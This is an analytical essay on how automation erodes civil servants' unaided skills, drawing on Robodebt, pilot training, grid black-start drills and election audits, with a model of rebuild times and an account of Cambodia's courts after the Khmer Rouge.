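Australia's Robodebt scheme used a similar shortcut with earnings. The welfare department estimated a person's fortnightly income by dividing the annual income in their tax records by 26. A student who earned A$26,000 in six months of work and then claimed benefits for six months would appear to have earned A$1,000 every fortnight, including while on benefits. The department would then tell the student to prove they hadn't earned that income or repay the benefits.

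Before Robodebt, compliance officers usually contacted employers to find out when someone had earned the money, though they sometimes averaged incomes, a method Robodebt later automated. The scheme began with a pilot in 2015, and by late 2016 the department was starting about 20,000 cases per week, up from about 20,000 per year before the scheme.

Some people in the department understood the problem. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme, which reported in July 2023, found that government lawyers had warned as early as 2014 that the proposal did not fit the law, but officials went ahead without changing it. In early 2017, Colleen Taylor, a veteran compliance officer, wrote to the head of the department to explain why the debts were wrong. The scheme continued after managers listened to her concerns.

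The first outside check came in March 2017, when Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that hears welfare appeals, ruled that income averaging alone could not prove a debt. The department did not appeal, and the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, so the ruling helped only one claimant and few others learned of it. The department kept relying on averaging until November 2019, days before it conceded a case in the Federal Court.

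Australia took about five years from the first legal warning to end the practice, although the knowledge needed to end it existed throughout. The government announced refunds in May 2020. A class action settlement that a court approved in 2021 covered about A$1.76 billion in unlawful debts claimed from some 433,000 people. In September 2025, the government agreed to pay a further A$475 million.

Robodebt suggests that skilled employees are a poor check on superiors who can ignore them. It is only weak evidence that automation destroys skill, because a reforming government could have put Taylor in charge of reviewing the debts on its first day.

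### The help that came from outside

The software ran for about two years in Denmark, less than two in Michigan and about four in Australia, so all three agencies still employed people who had done the work before. None of these cases shows what happens once those people have retired. They do show that an agency can stop a bad system in a day but needs years to repair the damage to records and people, even with experienced staff.

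Each agency also operated in a state where other institutions still worked. Denmark had independent auditors and outside lawyers, and Michigan's claimants could go to a federal court that did not use MiDAS. Australia had a judge-led inquiry that could make officials testify, and journalists in both Michigan and Australia had publicised the victims' stories for years. These institutions relied on their own human staff. If the appeal judges in Michigan had used software that spread earnings as MiDAS did, they would probably have confirmed many of the accusations.

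The three cases are also known because somebody caught the errors, so the record omits agencies whose mistakes nobody found. Robodebt and MiDAS demanded money from people who knew they did not owe it and had good reason to complain. If a tax system never selects a minister's friend for an audit, the omission produces no wrongful demand for anyone to challenge.

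## Why the loss can go unnoticed, and how to test for it and limit it

The loss of skill doesn't itself produce a wrongful demand that someone could challenge. A claimant whose benefit arrives on time has no reason to ask whether anyone at the agency could still calculate it without the software. Managers have little reason to ask, because they report how many cases they close and how long each one takes. Those figures can improve for years while the staff's ability to work unaided declines. Agencies tend to discover the loss only when the software fails or a new government wants work that the software can't do.

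### Output and unaided capacity

Rinta-Kahila and colleagues traced how this happened at the accounting firm that relied on asset-management software it had adopted in 2008. The software made so few mistakes that the tax office's queries, once routine, almost stopped. The firm asked one accountant to keep the others up to date, but it never tested their knowledge. One of them recalled tuning out during training because the software already handled the rules.

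To standardise the firm's IT, managers dropped the software in 2015, and the accountant in charge of maintaining the knowledge soon left. Some months later, clients and the tax office asked why the balance sheets did not match. Nobody had entered an adjustment that the old software used to make automatically, and some of the accountants hadn't known it was necessary.

The account relies heavily on people's recollections, but managers in a public agency could easily reason the same way. Because results were good, the managers saw no business case for maintaining skills, so the firm stopped enforcing its own training policy.

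Rahmandad and Repenning (2016), in *Capability erosion dynamics*, draw on two software development organisations and a simulation to describe a related trap. Managers who adjust the workload in search of the best balance can unintentionally overload their staff and erode the organisation's capability. A benefits manager could make a similar mistake by giving the software a few more types of claim each year, because each step would improve that year's figures.

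Suppose a benefits office measured its *unaided capacity*, the number of claims its staff could decide properly in a month without the automated system. These numbers are invented:

| | Before automation | Five years later |
|---|---|---|
| Staff | 200 | 160 |
| Staff who can decide a claim unaided | 200 | 125 |
| Claims each of them can decide unaided per month | 50 | 40 |
| Unaided capacity per month | 10,000 | 5,000 |
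| Claims the office actually decides per month | 10,000 | 12,000 |

Output has risen by 20% and claims decided per employee by 50%, so the annual report would look excellent. The office has lost half its capacity, but a careful reader who checked the headcount might conclude that it had lost only a fifth.

If the system then failed for three months, 21,000 claims would pile up. A reforming government could run into the same limit even if the system kept working. If it wanted people to re-examine 60,000 old refusals, the present staff would need a year, even if they did nothing else. The original staff could have done it in six months on the same terms.

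Real output figures are harder to interpret. The Social Security Administration (SSA), which pays pensions and disability benefits in the US, reported 26.5% more contacts with the public between October 2025 and April 2026 than in the same months two years earlier, even though it had 15% fewer permanent staff than in fiscal year 2024. Automation explains part of this. It handled almost 2.9 million calls a month on the national helpline in fiscal year 2025, up from about 300,000, according to the SSA Office of the Inspector General's *Social Security Administration's Telephone Metrics* (2025).

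But employees also answered 40% more calls on that line than two years before. The SSA had moved about 1,000 people a day there from its field offices, where employees answered 20% fewer calls. So SSA staff as a whole were getting more practice on the telephone. None of these figures measures how many employees could decide a disability claim without the agency's systems. Even a count of people on the phones may overstate what they can do. Many of the reassigned staff had never served the public and got only a few hours of training, according to CBPP's *Trump Administration Personnel Policies Harming Social Security Customer Service, Risk Lasting Damage*, a critical analysis by a Washington think tank.

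Managers also choose which figures to publish, and accurate figures can miss the problem, as they did when the Danish tax authority met its target while arrears rose. The inspector general found the SSA's telephone figures accurate, but the average wait of 7 minutes in September 2025 counted everyone who accepted a callback as waiting zero minutes. Callers who stayed on hold waited 19 minutes on average, and those who chose a callback waited about an hour. The agency had five commissioners or acting commissioners that year and changed its published measures as its leadership changed. It no longer publishes one of the wait times, according to Nextgov's *SSA phone wait times longer than publicly reported metrics, per OIG report* (2025). The commissioner said the agency changed its measures to avoid discouraging people from calling.

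### Losses that are public

Part of the loss is visible, because many governments publish headcounts, age profiles and vacancy rates. Auditors can also find lost expertise if they look for it. The Pentagon office that oversees tests of new weapons made large staff cuts in 2025. About a year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) reported that the remaining staff had more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes.

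Often the figures exist but nobody acts on them. OPM's loss of experienced staff is on record, but MeriTalk reports that the agency declined to give GAO documents or answer its written questions about the effects. OPM had also not carried out a February 2023 recommendation to plan for its skills gaps. *FEMA slashed staff without considering the effects on future disaster response* (Newhouse, 2026) reports a similar finding about FEMA, which had no strategic plan for how many staff it needed.

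These cuts were mainly political, and they were public knowledge. Better measurement would have helped the accounting firm, whose managers didn't know what they were losing, but it would do less for an agency whose leaders already know about the loss and accept it.

Headcounts miss some losses. The Partnership for Public Service regarded the deferred resignations as a loss of institutional knowledge even where agencies had hired replacements, according to Federal News Network's *Thousands of feds who took the DRP have essentially been replaced* (2026).

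The people who do the work may notice a loss before it appears in any statistic. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) calls this kind of harm "asymptomatic", but the cancer-treatment staff it quotes had noticed symptoms. One doctor compared the team's skill to a muscle shrinking from lack of use, and a physicist admitted doubting himself when he disagreed with the AI. *Managing the Human Fallback* (Singh, Ghosh and Dai, 2026) reports that about half of business leaders in a Boston Consulting Group survey already saw deskilling.

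It is therefore safer to say that the loss rarely appears in the figures that managers and parliaments act on than to say that nobody notices it.

An office whose staff had lost no skill would also report steady output, so steady output is not evidence of hidden loss. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) points out that the field evidence for AI deskilling consists of one contested colonoscopy study, the example of aviation, and some small or correlational findings. Only a test of unaided work can show whether the staff of a given office have lost skill.

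### What an agency could measure

*AI as Teammate* (2026), a paper on medical training, argues that of AI's harms to learners, deskilling is the easiest to detect, because people do worse on assessments they used to pass. But the decline shows only if somebody repeats the assessment. This method also doesn't work for beginners who have always worked with AI, because they have no earlier score for comparison.

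An agency could collect several indicators without much new technology:

| Indicator | What a bad result suggests | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Share of staff who have done the task unaided in the past year | Few people are still in practice | Easy cases count as much as hard ones |
| Novices per supervisor who can do the work unaided | Beginners have too few teachers | A good practitioner may teach badly |
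| Time to restore service in a drill without the system | The office depends on the software | Managers can put their best people on shift for an announced drill |
| Share of machine decisions that human reviewers overturn | A very low rate may mean that reviewers approve everything | A very accurate system also produces a low rate |

The overturn rate is the hardest measure to interpret. A rate of 0.5% could mean that the system is wrong 0.5% of the time and reviewers catch every error, or that it is wrong 5% of the time and they miss nine errors out of ten. An agency could find out by planting known errors. If it mixed 50 wrong decisions into a month's files and reviewers caught 45, they would probably be reading the files. If they caught only five, the review would be mostly a formality. The agency would have to remove the planted cases before they affected a real person.

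A physicist at the cancer clinic started a less formal test, a weekly bet in which the team predicted the treatment-planning software's output before running it. Whoever came closest won a coffee. A tax office could do the same with risk scores, although predicting a score isn't quite the same skill as judging a tax return.

Agencies currently have little of this information. Aberman, the entrepreneur who criticised federal AI statistics in FedScoop, argues that most agencies can't tell objectively whether their employees' own contribution gets better or worse when they work with AI. He promotes his own measure, so he has an interest in saying this.

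### Pilots, sailors, grid operators and election officials

Airlines have had to keep people in practice alongside automation for decades. In January 2013, the US aviation regulator encouraged airlines, but did not require them, to have pilots fly by hand more often. PBS reported that investigators later found that two of the nine airlines they visited discouraged manual flying in normal conditions.

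Manual practice may also preserve the wrong part of the skill. For *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner and his colleagues tested 16 airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Even pilots who said they rarely practised were still good at controlling the aircraft and scanning the instruments (Werfelman, 2015). They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display and recognising failed instruments. Their performance on these tasks was related to how often their minds wandered while the automation was flying.

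*Flying the Needles* (2016) is less reassuring about manual control. In the study, 126 randomly selected pilots flew a landing approach by hand, and precision differed significantly between groups with different levels of practice and training. The groups also differed in rank and in whether they flew short or long routes, so practice may not explain the whole difference.

Practicing manual flying takes simulator time and probably makes real flights somewhat less comfortable and efficient. The evidence suggests that practice helps, but that pilots also have to keep thinking about the flight while the automation is on. An auditor's job is mostly thinking, so practice for auditors would need to include choosing whom to audit and deciding what looks suspicious. Filling in the old forms by hand would preserve very little of their skill.

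The US Naval Academy dropped celestial navigation, which uses a sextant to find a ship's position from the sun and stars, in the late 1990s because satellite navigation was far more precise. It brought the subject back in 2015 out of concern that an enemy could jam or hack the satellite signals. The first students got about three hours of lessons, which is easy to fit in but hardly enough to train a practised navigator. There is little public evidence on how well these officers could cross an ocean without satellites. The US Merchant Marine Academy had never stopped teaching the subject, so the country still had instructors. An auditor-general's office or a university could likewise keep teaching the skills that a tax service no longer uses.

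Electricity grids need a plan for restarting after a total blackout, because most power stations can't start without power from outside. Operators keep a few *black-start* stations that can. North American rules require each of these to be tested at least every three years, and control-room staff to take part in regular restoration exercises. The exercises preserve people's ability to carry out the plan together, which a written plan alone can't do. They take staff time, and the stations cost money to maintain.

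When Spain and Portugal lost power on 28 April 2025, operators restored the grid by the next morning, partly by using hydroelectric stations that could start without power from the grid (black-start generators). Drills may well have helped, but nobody knows how long the restoration would have taken without them. Passing a test also doesn't guarantee that equipment will work in an emergency. During the Texas freeze of February 2021, when the grid came within minutes of collapse, many of the state's black-start generators had trouble running.

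Paper ballots have the strongest evidence behind them. Machines count the votes, and officials then check a random sample of the paper by hand. In a *risk-limiting audit*, which Colorado first used statewide in 2017, they keep sampling until the chance of accepting a wrong result is below a set limit. Suppose the limit is 5% and officials compare each sampled ballot with the machine's record of it. If they find no errors, the number of ballots they need is roughly

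$n \approx 6.2 / m$

where $m$ is the winner's margin as a share of the ballots cast. A 10-point margin takes about 62 ballots and a 1-point margin about 620, however many people voted.

In close races, officials may have to count far more. Georgia hand-counted all of its roughly five million presidential ballots in 2020. The count confirmed the winner and found several thousand votes that were missing from the original totals. Paper ballots are a record that doesn't depend on the machine, and almost anyone can learn to count them in an hour. Tax audits and benefit claims need such a record too, along with people who can judge what it means.

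### Safeguards for public offices

The nearest equivalent to manual flying is to have people decide a random share of cases. If the benefits office reserved 5% of its 12,000 monthly claims for people, 15 full-time caseworkers, or about 9% of the staff, would each decide 40 claims a month. Random selection would give them ordinary claims as well as strange ones. The office could also compare their decisions with the software's, much as election officials compare hand counts of paper ballots with machine counts. If all 160 employees shared the work, each would decide fewer than four claims a month, and nobody knows whether that is enough to stay in practice. A smaller group that rotated every few months might learn more.

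A staffing floor sets a minimum number of officials. A floor of 150 would not have stopped the office's unaided capacity from halving, since the office still has 160. Parliament could instead set a performance floor, such as requiring the office to show in an annual drill that it can decide 6,000 claims a month unaided. The office would then have to keep enough staff and keep them in practice.

Beginners need separate protection because they are often easier to dismiss. In 2025, an average of 19% of probationary employees left the US federal agencies that GAO examined, compared with 15% of all employees, according to Federal News Network's *Federal workforce losses had steeper impact on probationary employees* (2026). The Department of Agriculture lost nearly 42% of its probationary staff, but the Interior Department lost a smaller share of its probationary staff than of its whole workforce.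 A law could exempt a fixed number of training posts from hiring freezes, but the trainees would also need suitable work. According to Singh and colleagues, some institutions require people to handle a minimum number of cases without AI before they get access to it, or to commit to a judgment before they consult it.

Reserve lists of retired and former officials look cheap. Giving 100 retired auditors five paid days of practice a year would take 500 working days, or a little over two full-time jobs. In the earlier tax office example, having 100 retired auditors available instead of 25 cut the rebuild time from six years to three. Governments would have to keep the lists current, and former officials who had found better jobs might not come back.

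Public ownership of code and records would reduce dependence on vendors. The accounting firm's staff could still open old client files in the abandoned software, and they used these and exported spreadsheets to work out how it had made its calculations. That was enough for fairly simple cases, but the firm also had to call in the vendor's consultants. A state that owned the code and kept readable case files could at least start this work without the vendor's permission.

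### Costs, fairness and cancellation

Managers can reasonably object to paying for all this. In Singh and colleagues' model, keeping people involved lowers current output whenever the AI is better than they are. For a firm whose workers can't leave for a competitor, keeping them involved is worthwhile only as insurance against the AI failing. A more reliable system makes that insurance less valuable, so a sensible manager might cut back on practice as the software becomes very good. But this calculation leaves out the benefit to a later government that wants to investigate its predecessor. Parliament would probably have to fund practice for that purpose separately, because it doesn't help the agency meet its targets.

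Reserving claims for caseworkers also treats claimants unequally. If caseworkers get 5% of claims wrong and the software gets 2% wrong, sending 600 claims a month to caseworkers produces 18 extra mistakes a month. Those claimants may also wait longer. The office could reduce the harm by having a caseworker decide each claim first, then comparing the decision with the software's before sending it out. Caseworkers would still get practice and the office would catch some of the mistakes, but it would have to do the work twice. Claimants whose cases are left to software can also be the ones treated worse. Australians would have been better off under Robodebt if a person had checked their income with their employer.

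The most serious objection is that a ruler who wants fewer checks can cancel the safeguards. American law already requires the Pentagon to analyse the effects before it plans cuts to its civilian workforce. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) found that the department had shrunk that workforce by about 10% in 2025 without analysing the effects consistently. The department made much of the reduction through deferred resignations and a hiring freeze, outside the normal budget planning that the requirement covers. *Pentagon failed to assess impact of cuts to civilian workforce, watchdog finds* (Noury, 2026) reports that the White House budget director, Russ Vought, had said GAO "shouldn't exist" and later told agencies that its views were "not binding".

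GAO has been shrinking too. It avoided a proposed 40% cut, but its 2027 budget request would fund about 10% fewer posts than it had at the end of fiscal year 2024, according to FedScoop's *GAO's IT division has been 'hard hit' by departures*.

Dividing the safeguards among several institutions would make them harder to cancel all at once. A professional association could keep the reserve list, and a national archive or the courts could hold copies of the records. A determined government with a large majority could still abolish most of these safeguards.

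If a benefits office kept its caseworkers in practice for eight years and a new minister then stopped the programme, their skills would begin to fade only after that. A duty to write an impact analysis leaves much less behind when a government ignores it.

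## What determines how long rebuilding takes

Caseworkers who stay in practice can also train the new staff a government needs to rebuild an office. An office that has 1,000 experienced officials and needs 10,000 can't simply hire the other 9,000, because they need training. The 1,000 train the first newcomers, who later train others, so the office grows slowly at first and then faster.

### A model of rebuilding

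The model below is an illustration. It comes from no published study, and its numbers are invented.

Suppose each experienced official brings $g$ novices a year to competence, and a share $a$ of the experienced staff leaves each year. The number of experienced staff then grows at a net rate of $g - a$ a year. If an office has $S_0$ of them left and needs $S^*$, its rebuild time in years is

$T = \ln(S^*/S_0)/(g - a)$

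The logarithm appears because the growth compounds. Going from 100 officials to 200 takes as long as going from 5,000 to 10,000.

Suppose an office needs 10,000 experienced staff. Each experienced employee brings one novice to competence every four years, so $g$ is 0.25, and 5% leave each year, so $a$ is 0.05. The experienced staff then grows at a net rate of 20% a year and doubles about every 3.5 years.

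| Experienced staff left | Years to reach 10,000 |
|---|---|
| 5,000 | 3.5 |
| 1,000 | 11.5 |
| 100 | 23 |
| 0 | No finite answer |

An office with 100 people left has a fiftieth as many teachers as an office with 5,000, but it takes less than seven times as long to rebuild. Even a small remaining staff therefore helps a lot. If nobody is left, the formula no longer applies, and the teachers have to come from elsewhere, such as retirement, a university or another country.

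The formula also gives no finite answer if $g$ is no larger than $a$, because an office that loses people at least as fast as it trains them never grows, however many it starts with. A reforming government that hires many people but pays them badly could end up in this position.

### The last years of a hiring freeze

Suppose the same office stops hiring. Careers last 40 years and the staff are spread evenly across career stages, so a fortieth of the original staff retires each year.

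| Length of freeze | Staff left | Years to rebuild |
|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 7,500 | 1.4 |
| 20 years | 5,000 | 3.5 |
| 30 years | 2,500 | 6.9 |
| 38 years | 500 | 15 |

The time needed to rebuild grows slowly for the first decades of the freeze and then quickly. The freeze takes 20 years to halve the staff, ten more to halve it again, then five, then two and a half, and each halving adds 3.5 years to the rebuild. The first year of the freeze adds about a month and a half, and the 38th year adds two years.

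This makes it harder to argue for stopping the freeze in time. A finance ministry that reviewed the freeze after ten years would find that it could fully reverse the effects in 17 months, which is a reasonable argument for continuing.

The figure for 38 years is also too optimistic, because the 500 people left are all within two years of retirement and far more than 5% of them will go each year. If they retire on schedule, they will leave about 160 successors, and the rebuild will take nearly 23 years rather than 15. A government in that position should probably offer them very generous terms to stay.

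### Changing the assumptions

The formula assumes that newcomers are competent and can teach immediately. If training takes three years, the times in the first table rise from 3.5 years to 9, from 11.5 to 22 and from 23 to 41. They rise because nobody finishes training in the first three years while experienced people keep leaving, and each later group must also finish training before it can teach.

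Training time strongly affects whether the loss can be reversed in practice, because the rebuild has to fit into the reform window. Under the simple formula, a government with a four-year term could undo a freeze of up to 22 years. If training takes three years, it could undo a freeze of only about two years, or about 17 if it won a second term.

Training also took three years in the earlier tax office example, yet that office grew from 25 auditors to more than 400 in six years. Each auditor there taught four novices at once, whereas here each teaches fewer than one on average. Veterans could probably teach many more novices if they stopped handling cases, but then the backlog of cases would grow.

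The value of 0.25 for $g$ is a guess. Denmark's new debt collection agency gives a rough idea of how fast an agency can hire. Almost 700 people joined it in 2018, about two for every three staff-years spent on debt collection in early 2017. But $g$ counts only people who have become competent, and the agency still fell far behind that year in reopening suspect cases. An agency can evidently hire much faster than it can build the ability to do careful work.

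Departures are better documented. In 2025, 15% of employees left the US federal agencies that GAO examined. If an office lost people at that rate throughout a rebuild, its net growth would fall from 20% to 10%, and every rebuilding time in the first table would double. Buyouts and layoffs made 2025 an abnormal year, so 15% is better treated as a stress test than as a typical rate.

Because skills fade, $S_0$ should count only the people who can still do the work unaided. If half the remaining staff have lost the skill, the rebuild takes 3.5 years longer, whatever the size of the office. This is probably the easiest part of the loss to repair, since experienced staff tend to relearn quickly.

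Recalling retirees speeds up rebuilding most when few staff are left. Bringing back 400 of them cuts the rebuild from 23 years to 15 for the office with 100 staff, but shortens it by less than five months for the office with 5,000. The retirees will also leave again soon, so the office has to use them as teachers quickly.

Classroom teaching changes the result most at the bottom. If an academy turns out $c$ competent officials a year, independently of how many the office employs, the rebuild time becomes

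$T = \ln\left(\dfrac{S^* + c/(g-a)}{S_0 + c/(g-a)}\right)/(g - a)$

If an academy supplies 200 graduates a year, an office with no staff left reaches 10,000 staff in 12 years. With 1,000 graduates a year, it takes about five and a half. So the steep rise in rebuilding time at the end of a freeze depends on the assumption that people can learn the job only from those who do it. That assumption is too strict for tax law or court procedure, which universities teach, but seems more reasonable for interviewing a suspect or sensing that a set of accounts is false. The academy would also need staff who knew the work, and a country that had automated for 40 years might not have any.

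### Whether there is a point of no return

In this model, the loss gets steeply worse but stays reversible until the last teacher has gone. Sahoo (2026) argues instead, in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, that a state's capacity can't recover at all once it falls below a certain threshold. In the paper's scenario, governments hand decisions to artificial general intelligence, AI that can match people across most intellectual work. These systems amplify the most vivid crisis, and governments respond by moving money and analysts away from long-term work. The people who could have questioned the machines' advice leave or fall out of practice.

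The main equation is

$C_{t+1} = C_t(1 - \delta D_t - \alpha U_t)$

Here $C_t$ is the human capacity to contest and change the AI's recommendations in year $t$, and $D_t$ is the share of decisions made without human deliberation. $U_t$ is 1 if the capacity goes unused that year and 0 if people use it. Sahoo sets $\delta$, the yearly loss from full delegation, at 0.08 and $\alpha$, the yearly loss from disuse, at 0.09. In a second equation, delegation increases when crises get more attention and when capacity falls, so losing capacity leads to further loss.

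With these values, capacity reaches the threshold after 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as a formal register for challenging AI decisions delay this to between 25 and 35 years. Across the other values Sahoo tried, the time without safeguards ranges from 8 to 50 years.

No term in the main equation can make capacity rise. If a government ended all delegation and put every official back to work, $D_t$ and $U_t$ would both be zero, and capacity would stay where it was indefinitely. The model therefore assumes that lost capacity stays lost, which is the question in dispute. Sahoo considers the threshold robust because it appears with every set of values, but every set went into the same equation. The paper also reports that its most ambitious package of reforms puts capacity on a path to recovery, which the equation as printed can't produce.

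The threshold has no stated value either. A state that delegates everything and leaves its capacity unused loses 17% of its remaining capacity each year, so it would cross a threshold of 50% in less than four years and a threshold of 5% in a little over 16.

Sahoo takes the two rates from other studies, which support them only weakly. The sources for the claim that complex skills fade by 10% to 20% a month include *No temporal decay in verbal short-term memory*. Sahoo also converts monthly losses of 5% to 15% into a yearly rate of roughly 8% to 12%, although a loss of 5% a month compounds to 46% a year.

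The only historical check on the 15-to-35-year results uses the US federal budget. Sahoo reports that spending on prevention and long-term planning fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, or from 86% of total federal spending to 52%. Those figures imply a total of about $175 billion, but the federal government spends trillions. Even correct figures would measure spending rather than what officials can do. So the results aren't based on any measurement of capacity and shouldn't be used as a forecast.

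Sahoo's verbal argument is better than the equation. Sahoo argues that rebuilding becomes infeasible because spending on people has to compete with spending on AI systems, which look like much better value. That could well stop a government that cares only about cost. It applies less to one that has just won an election by promising to restore human auditors, though that government would presumably still face the cost objection in every annual budget.

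There could still be a threshold below which an office can't rebuild, if small offices can't spare anyone to teach. Suppose urgent cases always occupy 80 officials. An office of 100 then has 20 teachers, who bring five novices a year to competence, and five people leave each year, so its size stays the same. At the same rates, an office of 99 shrinks until nobody is left, while an office of 200 has 120 teachers and reaches 10,000 officials in about 23 years.

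This resembles the hysteresis that Battu described, in which capacity keeps falling even after people stop relying on AI. But the office of 100 could still recover by recalling another 100 retirees, or its minister could set aside half the urgent cases for a few years. Both options would be unpopular but possible, so falling below such a threshold makes rebuilding harder, not hopeless.

### How fast whole states have improved

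Evidence on how quickly real states build capacity comes mostly from international ratings. In *Fragile States*, Pritchett and de Weijer (2010) estimated how long a typical fragile country would need to reach a "good enough" level of government. One of their measures, from the *International Country Risk Guide*, rates the quality of a country's bureaucracy from 0 to 4. The 18 countries then classified as fragile averaged 1. Pritchett and de Weijer set a target of 2.5, about the level of Kenya or Malawi, and divided the 1.5-point gap by the yearly pace at which other countries had improved between 1985 and 2009.

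Guyana improved fastest, by 3 points in 24 years. At that pace, the typical fragile country would reach the target in 12 years. It would take 20 years at the average pace of the 20 fastest countries, and 116 years at the average pace of developing countries that were not fragile. The fragile countries had been getting worse, so they would never reach the target if that trend continued.

The same method gives these times for other measures:

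| Measure | Years at the pace of the 20 fastest | Years at the pace of the fastest country to pass the target |
|---|---|---|
| Bureaucratic quality | 20 | 12 |
| Corruption | 27 | 14 |
| Military in politics | 17 | 10 |
| Government effectiveness | 36 | 13 |
| Rule of law | 41 | 17 |

The World Bank's *World Development Report 2011* reprints these estimates from Pritchett and de Weijer, so it isn't independent evidence for them. It describes them as the range that the fastest reformers of the 20th century achieved. That description is too broad, since the ratings start in 1985 for the first three measures and cover only 1996 to 2008 for the other two. The report concludes that countries can transform their security, justice and economic institutions "within a generation", which is consistent with the table provided the country is among the fastest.

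The claim that some states would need centuries comes from a different calculation. Pritchett, Woolcock and Andrews (2010), in *Capability Traps?*, wanted to know how long weak states would take to match Singapore, but they had no ratings going back to independence. They assumed that every country had started at Somalia's current level, about the lowest there is. A country's yearly pace is then

(its current score − Somalia's score) / years since independence

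and the time it needs is its remaining distance from Singapore divided by that pace.

After 204 years of independence, Haiti scored 2.2 points above Somalia and 6.8 points below Singapore on a ten-point scale of government effectiveness. At a pace of 2.2 points every 204 years, it would take Haiti more than 600 years to reach Singapore's level. The same calculation on another index gives over 4,000 years. Pritchett and colleagues call these figures "just illustrative arithmetic" and say they are not predictions.

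The assumption about Somalia probably makes progress look faster than it was, because many countries had more capacity than that at independence. It also produces odd comparisons. The Republic of Congo scored slightly lower than Haiti on government effectiveness, yet it needs only about 160 years by this method, because it became independent in 1960 and its calculated rate of progress is therefore much faster.

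*Folk and the Formula* (Pritchett 2013) avoids guessing at starting points by using measured changes between 1998 and 2008. It takes an index from the Quality of Government Institute in Sweden, which averages ratings for the rule of law, corruption and bureaucratic quality, and rescales it to run from 0 to 10. It sets a threshold of 6.5, roughly the score of the lowest-rated rich countries. Mexico scored 5.25 and, at its pace over that decade, would take 107 years to reach the threshold. Ethiopia would take about 300, though ten years is a short period from which to project three centuries. Of 87 developing countries, 62 got worse over the decade.

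### Why these estimates fit the question poorly

All of these ratings depend heavily on the judgment of experts, who may reward appearances. Pritchett and de Weijer warn that a rating may measure how closely a government's laws and organisation charts resemble those of a well-run state, rather than what its officials can do. They call copying these forms *isomorphic mimicry*, after harmless flies that evolved to look like bees.

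Dividing a gap by a yearly pace also assumes that every point on the scale is equally hard to gain, and Pritchett and colleagues admit they can't tell whether it is. The ratings may only rank countries, in which case "half a point a year" has no clear meaning. Picking the fastest countries in hindsight also favours those whose scores rose partly by luck or because raters changed their opinions, so the 12-year figure may be too short even for a country like Guyana.

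A worse flaw for automated states is that the ratings don't measure staff skill. An expert who rates a tax office sees whether it sends out correct bills on time and whether it takes bribes. An office that runs entirely on software could do very well on both, even if none of its staff could audit a shop. Denmark has a perfect 10 in Pritchett's version of the index, which runs to 2008, although its tax authority was by then already losing experienced staff and planning around software that later failed. The ratings did not reflect this loss of human skill, and they would be no better at detecting its recovery.

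Most of the fragile states in the data never had a large, competent civil service to restore, and many were poor or at war. A rich country that had automated its offices would still have universities, a functioning tax base, old case files and perhaps some retired officials, so it should be able to rebuild faster than a country that is building for the first time. The ratings weakly support this, since Iraq's score for regulatory quality rose more than twice as fast as that of Romania, the quickest country to pass the target. But Pritchett and de Weijer describe Iraq's rise as a recovery from a disastrous level to a very bad one, so it may show only that the first part of a recovery is easy.

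Outside help, however, may be harder to find than it was for fragile states, which could borrow police trainers and tax advisers from countries whose own services worked. If most rich countries automate at about the same time, a government that wants to rebuild may find that its neighbours have no experienced auditors to lend.

The ratings also cover whole countries. A government may need to restore only its audit office and its fraud investigators, which should take less time than raising the standard of every ministry. Guyana's 12 years are close to the 11.5 that the formula gives for an office with a tenth of its staff left, but only by coincidence, since Guyana's figure is based on points on an expert's scale and the formula's figure is for hypothetical staff.

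Pritchett and de Weijer's warning about "premature load bearing" applies to rebuilding after automation better than their numbers do. They compare a weak state to an injured athlete who puts weight on the leg too early. Governments and donors ask new institutions to do difficult work immediately, and the strain can destroy the little capacity that exists. A reforming minister with 100 investigators would be under great pressure to assign all of them to the previous government's files, leaving none to train the next hundred.

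## Rebuilding after purges, war and state collapse

Several states have had to rebuild courts, ministries or police forces after killings, purges or defeat in war. In Cambodia, perhaps a dozen legal professionals remained in 1979, so even a minister with 100 investigators would be better off than its government was then. These states usually lost their staff suddenly, whereas automation might reduce an office's staff over decades. Some also lost buildings and files. But like a government trying to reverse automation, they needed trained people they didn't have. Their histories give some idea of how long it takes to restore staff numbers, and how much longer it takes before the work is done properly.

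### Cambodia's courts after the Khmer Rouge

The Khmer Rouge, a communist movement that ruled Cambodia from April 1975 to January 1979, executed educated people as class enemies, ransacked the courts and the law school, and destroyed law books. *They Killed All the Lawyers* (Neilson 1996) cites estimates of 400 to 600 legal professionals before 1975. As few as six to twelve were alive and still in Cambodia when Vietnamese troops drove the Khmer Rouge out.

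The new Vietnamese-backed government set up its first courts in May 1980 but did not open a school for judges and prosecutors until 1982. The first course lasted three months. Later ones lasted five, and from 1986 students took a two-year diploma. Every course included a large amount of Marxist-Leninist philosophy. Some of the teachers had a first degree in law, but many had only completed the school's own two-year course. The earlier formula for rebuild time would count these graduates as full teachers, even though they could hardly teach what they had never learned.

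By the early 1990s Cambodia had between 70 and 90 judges, who heard very few cases. The court in Phnom Penh, a city of more than 800,000 people, reported 133 criminal cases from 1981 to 1991, about 13 a year. One provincial court held four trials in a decade. This was partly due to a shortage of skill, but the police and the army also dealt with most suspects themselves and expected judges to confirm their decisions. Many people preferred to take their disputes to village officials or monks.

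The number of lawyers recovered even more slowly. Cambodia had about five in 1993, for a population of 7 million, according to the legal defence group International Bridges to Justice (2012). The criminal code that a United Nations mission helped to draft in 1992 therefore let anyone with a secondary education defend an accused person.

That mission brought more than 20,000 people to Cambodia and cost over $3 billion, but it could not make the courts act against the ruling party. In January 1993 it appointed an Australian barrister as special prosecutor to handle political violence before the elections. His office issued warrants, which led to four arrests. In two of these cases the minister of justice phoned the judge and told him not to proceed, and the judge obeyed. Neilson reports that the minister considered it part of his job to punish judges for incorrect judgments.

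By 1995 there were 140 judges, and foreign lawyers and judges were working alongside provincial courts as mentors. Another 42 finished training that December but were still waiting to start work in mid-1996, because the two coalition parties could not agree on who should sit on the council that appoints judges. Sitting judges earned $20 a month when a family needed at least $100, so some also drove cycle rickshaws, and many people believed that judges took money from the winning side in a case.

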